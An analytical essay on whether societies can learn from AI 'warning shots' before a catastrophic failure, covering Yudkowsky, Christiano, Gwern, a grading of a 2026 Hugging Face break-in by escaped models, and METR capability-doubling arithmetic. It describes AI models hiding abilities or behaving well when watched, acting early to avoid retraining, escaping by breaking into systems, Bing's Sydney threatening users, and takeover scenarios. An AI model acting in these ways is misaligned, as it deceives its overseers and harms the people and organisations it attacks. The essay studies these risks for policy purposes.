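Few people dispute that a society cannot learn from its own extinction, but it could still learn from smaller failures. Kennedy and Khrushchev set up the hotline without first fighting a nuclear war. For AI, much depends on whether the smaller failures resemble the fatal one closely enough to be worth studying.

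In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued that developers must succeed on the first critical try, the first attempt to align or contain an AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Even if they have tested their method on a hundred weaker systems, he expects some of the worst problems to appear only in stronger ones. A weak model can't fool its developers, so they can't use it to find out whether their method prevents deception. A strong one might recognise a test and behave well until nobody could stop it.

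Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers understand their systems well enough to learn much from failures. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they contrast AI companies with aviation officials, who know aircraft well enough to keep fatal accidents below one in twenty million flight hours. Chatbots were still flattering their users in August 2025, months after highly publicised cases of psychosis and suicide, and no developer could say what inside the model caused the flattery. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the companies to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the cause. OpenAI's findings after the 2026 break-in only partly resolve this doubt.

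They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the early failures look harmless. A disaster large enough to frighten everyone would probably involve a fairly weak AI. Suppose a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon. The company could reply that the real danger was bad people, and that it had to build a better AI quickly to defend everyone against pandemics. This reply would be hard to answer because it would be partly right.

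### COVID as a rehearsal

In 2022 Soares argued that the world had already tested how governments respond to a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that could alert people to a larger danger. Since early 2021 he had been urging people worried about AI to practice by pushing for better protection against pandemics. Restricting gain-of-function research ought to have been far easier than restraining AI, because few scientists do it, governments often pay for it, and in his view it brings little benefit. AI companies have enormous sums at stake, and the danger from AI is more abstract.

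The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet campaigners had come nowhere near a global ban. Soares wrote that anyone who still expects governments to act after a warning shot needs to explain why sensible advisers would have much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that governments have acted forcefully on other dangers, including some that had not yet done harm. The United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed and organised the search for asteroids. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. Other readers thought that a government can be good at a hard task and bad at an easier one, so COVID is only one example.

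People with lobbying experience thought Soares had given up too soon. Campaigners for a major American law normally expect it to take six to ten years, with several defeats along the way. In 2022 Congress let Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, negotiate some drug prices, after an eight-year campaign that cost one foundation about $100 million. Gain-of-function research also gives their view some support. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that by August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding this research, though governments had hardly begun to coordinate on it. But a reform that takes six to ten years is little help if the critical try comes sooner.

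One reader suggested that a warning shot might instead persuade the companies to slow down without any new law. This came closest to what happened in 2026, when OpenAI paused training twice and Congress passed no AI law.

### Practising on weaker systems

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's pessimism in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought AI systems might seize power abruptly, without clear warning, and that governments might respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, but COVID made him less confident.

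Christiano also accepted that developers have to succeed on the critical try. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that they can learn nothing beforehand, which he rejected. Researchers can build small models that fail in the feared ways and study them. They can set standards for understanding a model's internal workings and see how far they fall short. They can even study deception in advance by looking for models that behave better when someone is watching. Christiano thought that training would select against a model that hid its abilities, since companies reward models for impressive work. People would therefore see somewhat weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the dangerous one appeared.

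Christiano's main worry was that nothing compels developers to use what they learn, because a company can build a valuable product without solving alignment. He concluded that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. An AI company whose safety method would fail on a stronger model loses nothing until it builds that model, whereas an airline whose aircraft crash loses passengers and has to find the cause.

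Two features of current AI make clumsy early failures more likely than Yudkowsky's account suggests. First, companies often retrain and replace their models. A model with its own aims might expect retraining to change them, so it might act early despite poor odds, though it might instead let its successors act if it expected them to share its aims. Second, models have very uneven abilities. One may be expert at breaking into computers but bad at judging whether anyone will notice. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this description, since the models were skilled enough to get in but careless enough that the company announced an intrusion before OpenAI knew the cause. A more capable model might be more careful.

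The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work and businesses won't trust AI with risky tasks until they have tested it at length. Failures would then come one at a time, in particular industries, and the firms responsible would suffer for them, as Uber and Cruise did with self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no critical try, and think governments should concentrate on making society resilient to many kinds of accident.

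Some recent evidence supports them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. But slow adoption only limits the harm that AI does once customers are using it. Businesses being cautious could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests.

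### Would anyone recognise the warning?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that people infer warning shots rather than observe them directly. Someone's promise to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore circular, because it means worrying after an event that worries them. A warning shot by definition comes before anything terrible has happened, so anyone who prefers to can call it a minor bug.

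Gwern's example is Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in early 2023, when it threatened some of its users. The threats were funny because Sydney had no means of carrying them out. Microsoft patched the chatbot, the episode became a joke, and in 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern compares this to a small child who coldly threatens to kill someone. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent, but nobody has comparable experience of how AI systems turn out.

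How much a disaster would change someone's estimate of AI risk depends partly on their starting estimate. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, participants who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe put the risk at about 0.1 percent. They said that escalating AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate to only 0.25 percent, which multiplies the odds by 2.5. Someone who started at 20 percent and gave the incidents the same weight would end up at about 38 percent. The sceptics may have raised their estimate so little because they assumed that such incidents would bring strict regulation and so reduce the remaining risk.

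In 2026 several writers who want to halt the development of superintelligence drew up eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. They graded pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure against these conditions, but left escaped AI systems for later work. The table applies the same conditions to the Hugging Face break-in. Some of the grades are debatable.

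| Condition | What it requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Yes |
| Timely | It comes early enough for prevention | Unclear, it depends how close the critical try is |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | No, nobody was hurt and there was little to see |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Partly, the news broke within days but the details took weeks |
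| Unexpected | It goes beyond what the audience thought plausible | Partly, models had already tried to escape in laboratory tests |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI was materially involved | Mostly, though some critics blamed weak security |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Partly, some politicians called for bans but investors stayed keen |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has well-placed supporters | Partly, Congress had several bills but could not pass one |

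The weakest grade is for making an impression on the public. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, to suspend operations, and drivers queued for petrol. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. That attack was more sophisticated than the one on Colonial, but people outside the security world hardly remember it. Hugging Face lost some private data, and most people had no reason to notice.

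People also disagreed about what was to blame. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in MIT Technology Review that the break-in was fundamentally a security failure, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts blame from the company to its product. They are right that OpenAI was responsible. But people who accept only this part of the explanation will ask for better security and see no reason to slow the development of stronger models.

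A much deadlier event could meet some of these conditions less well. If somebody used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never prove it, just as scientists still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began. Doctors would meanwhile be using AI to fight the disease, which would make people more enthusiastic about AI. Cyberattacks have a similar effect. Anthropic has justified continuing to develop models that hackers can misuse by saying that the same abilities are crucial for defence.

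The framework is probably too strict for modest reforms. The ozone hole was neither sudden nor visibly harmful, so it would fail at least one of the conditions, perhaps two, yet governments cut CFCs soon after scientists found it. But that remedy was cheap, whereas the framework's proponents want to stop companies from building their most valuable product. A warning may well have to meet nearly all eight conditions to bring that about. They conclude that such a warning may never come, and that people should act without waiting for one.

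### How far AI moves in one learning cycle

Christiano has become much more worried since 2022, when he put the chance that humanity would lose control to AI in this way at roughly 20 percent. He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, named after the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that no person or government could stop them. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as calling a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Hinton was also alarmed.

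Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that the lectures covered the Hugging Face break-in. Christiano said that recent events were roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad. When Patel (2026) asked him about the coming year in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of takeover closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He also doubted that companies' risk assessment and governance were mature enough to notice when things were going wrong and respond.

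These figures are one expert's judgement, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. Three years would be enough time for two learning cycles like the one after the Cerritos collision, which took 16 months, but only one like that after the first 737 MAX crash, which took 26 months.

AI would also change during each cycle. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task the model should complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it measures the task's difficulty, not how long the model works. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now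 complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Dividing the number of months between an event and the resulting rule by 3.6 gives the number of doublings. For Cerritos, 16 ÷ 3.6 is about 4.4 doublings, so the tasks models can do would become about 22 times as long. A rule written for week-long tasks would take effect when models could do tasks of about five months. The last column uses the slower long-run rate that METR (2026) estimated in January, a doubling every 196 days, or 6.4 months.

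| From event to response | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in task length | Growth at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face admission to White House accord (voluntary) | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Cuban missile crisis to hotline | 8 | 2.2 | 5 times | 2 times |
| Cerritos collision to law on collision-avoidance devices | 16 | 4.4 | 22 times | 6 times |
| Lehman's collapse to Dodd-Frank | 22 | 6.1 | 69 times | 11 times |
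| First 737 MAX crash to certification law | 26 | 7.2 | 150 times | 16 times |
| News of the ozone hole to Montreal Protocol | 28 | 7.8 | 220 times | 20 times |

Aviation regulators never faced anything like this, because aircraft change slowly.

The result depends mainly on the doubling time, which has held up well so far. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The task lengths are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

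It is less clear what the growth means outside the tests. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's figures and 41 times those in Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rates in the table, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, so useful ability may be growing more slowly than test scores. Task length also does not measure danger, and nobody knows what length, if any, would mean that a model could take over.

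Progress could also speed up. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The public can't check METR's estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

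The calculation also assumes that nobody slows AI down before the rule takes effect. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of a doubling, and applied to one company. A long pause by all the leading developers would make the table irrelevant. Christiano wants the companies to stop work on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He told Patel that slowing down later would be more dangerous, because someone might steal a powerful model, or the methods for building it, while its developer was holding back.

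Officials can make rules much faster when they already have the power to do so. The FCC took 18 days to rule on cloned voices. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by only about 12 percent in that time. Congress could therefore save more time by giving a regulator authority over frontier models before the next accident than by passing its next emergency law a few months sooner.

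AI might also help people to keep up. In 2022 Christiano expected that systems able to double the pace of AI research would also greatly speed up alignment research, so that researchers could learn much more in 16 months than they used to. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is close to doubling the pace of AI research. A similar gain in alignment research is doubtful, because models did badly at designing tests of AI, which is a large part of overseeing it. Christiano still hopes that AI systems will work out how to control their successors, but he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Faster research would also do little about delays caused by elections and bargaining between parties, which stopped the Senate's bills in September.
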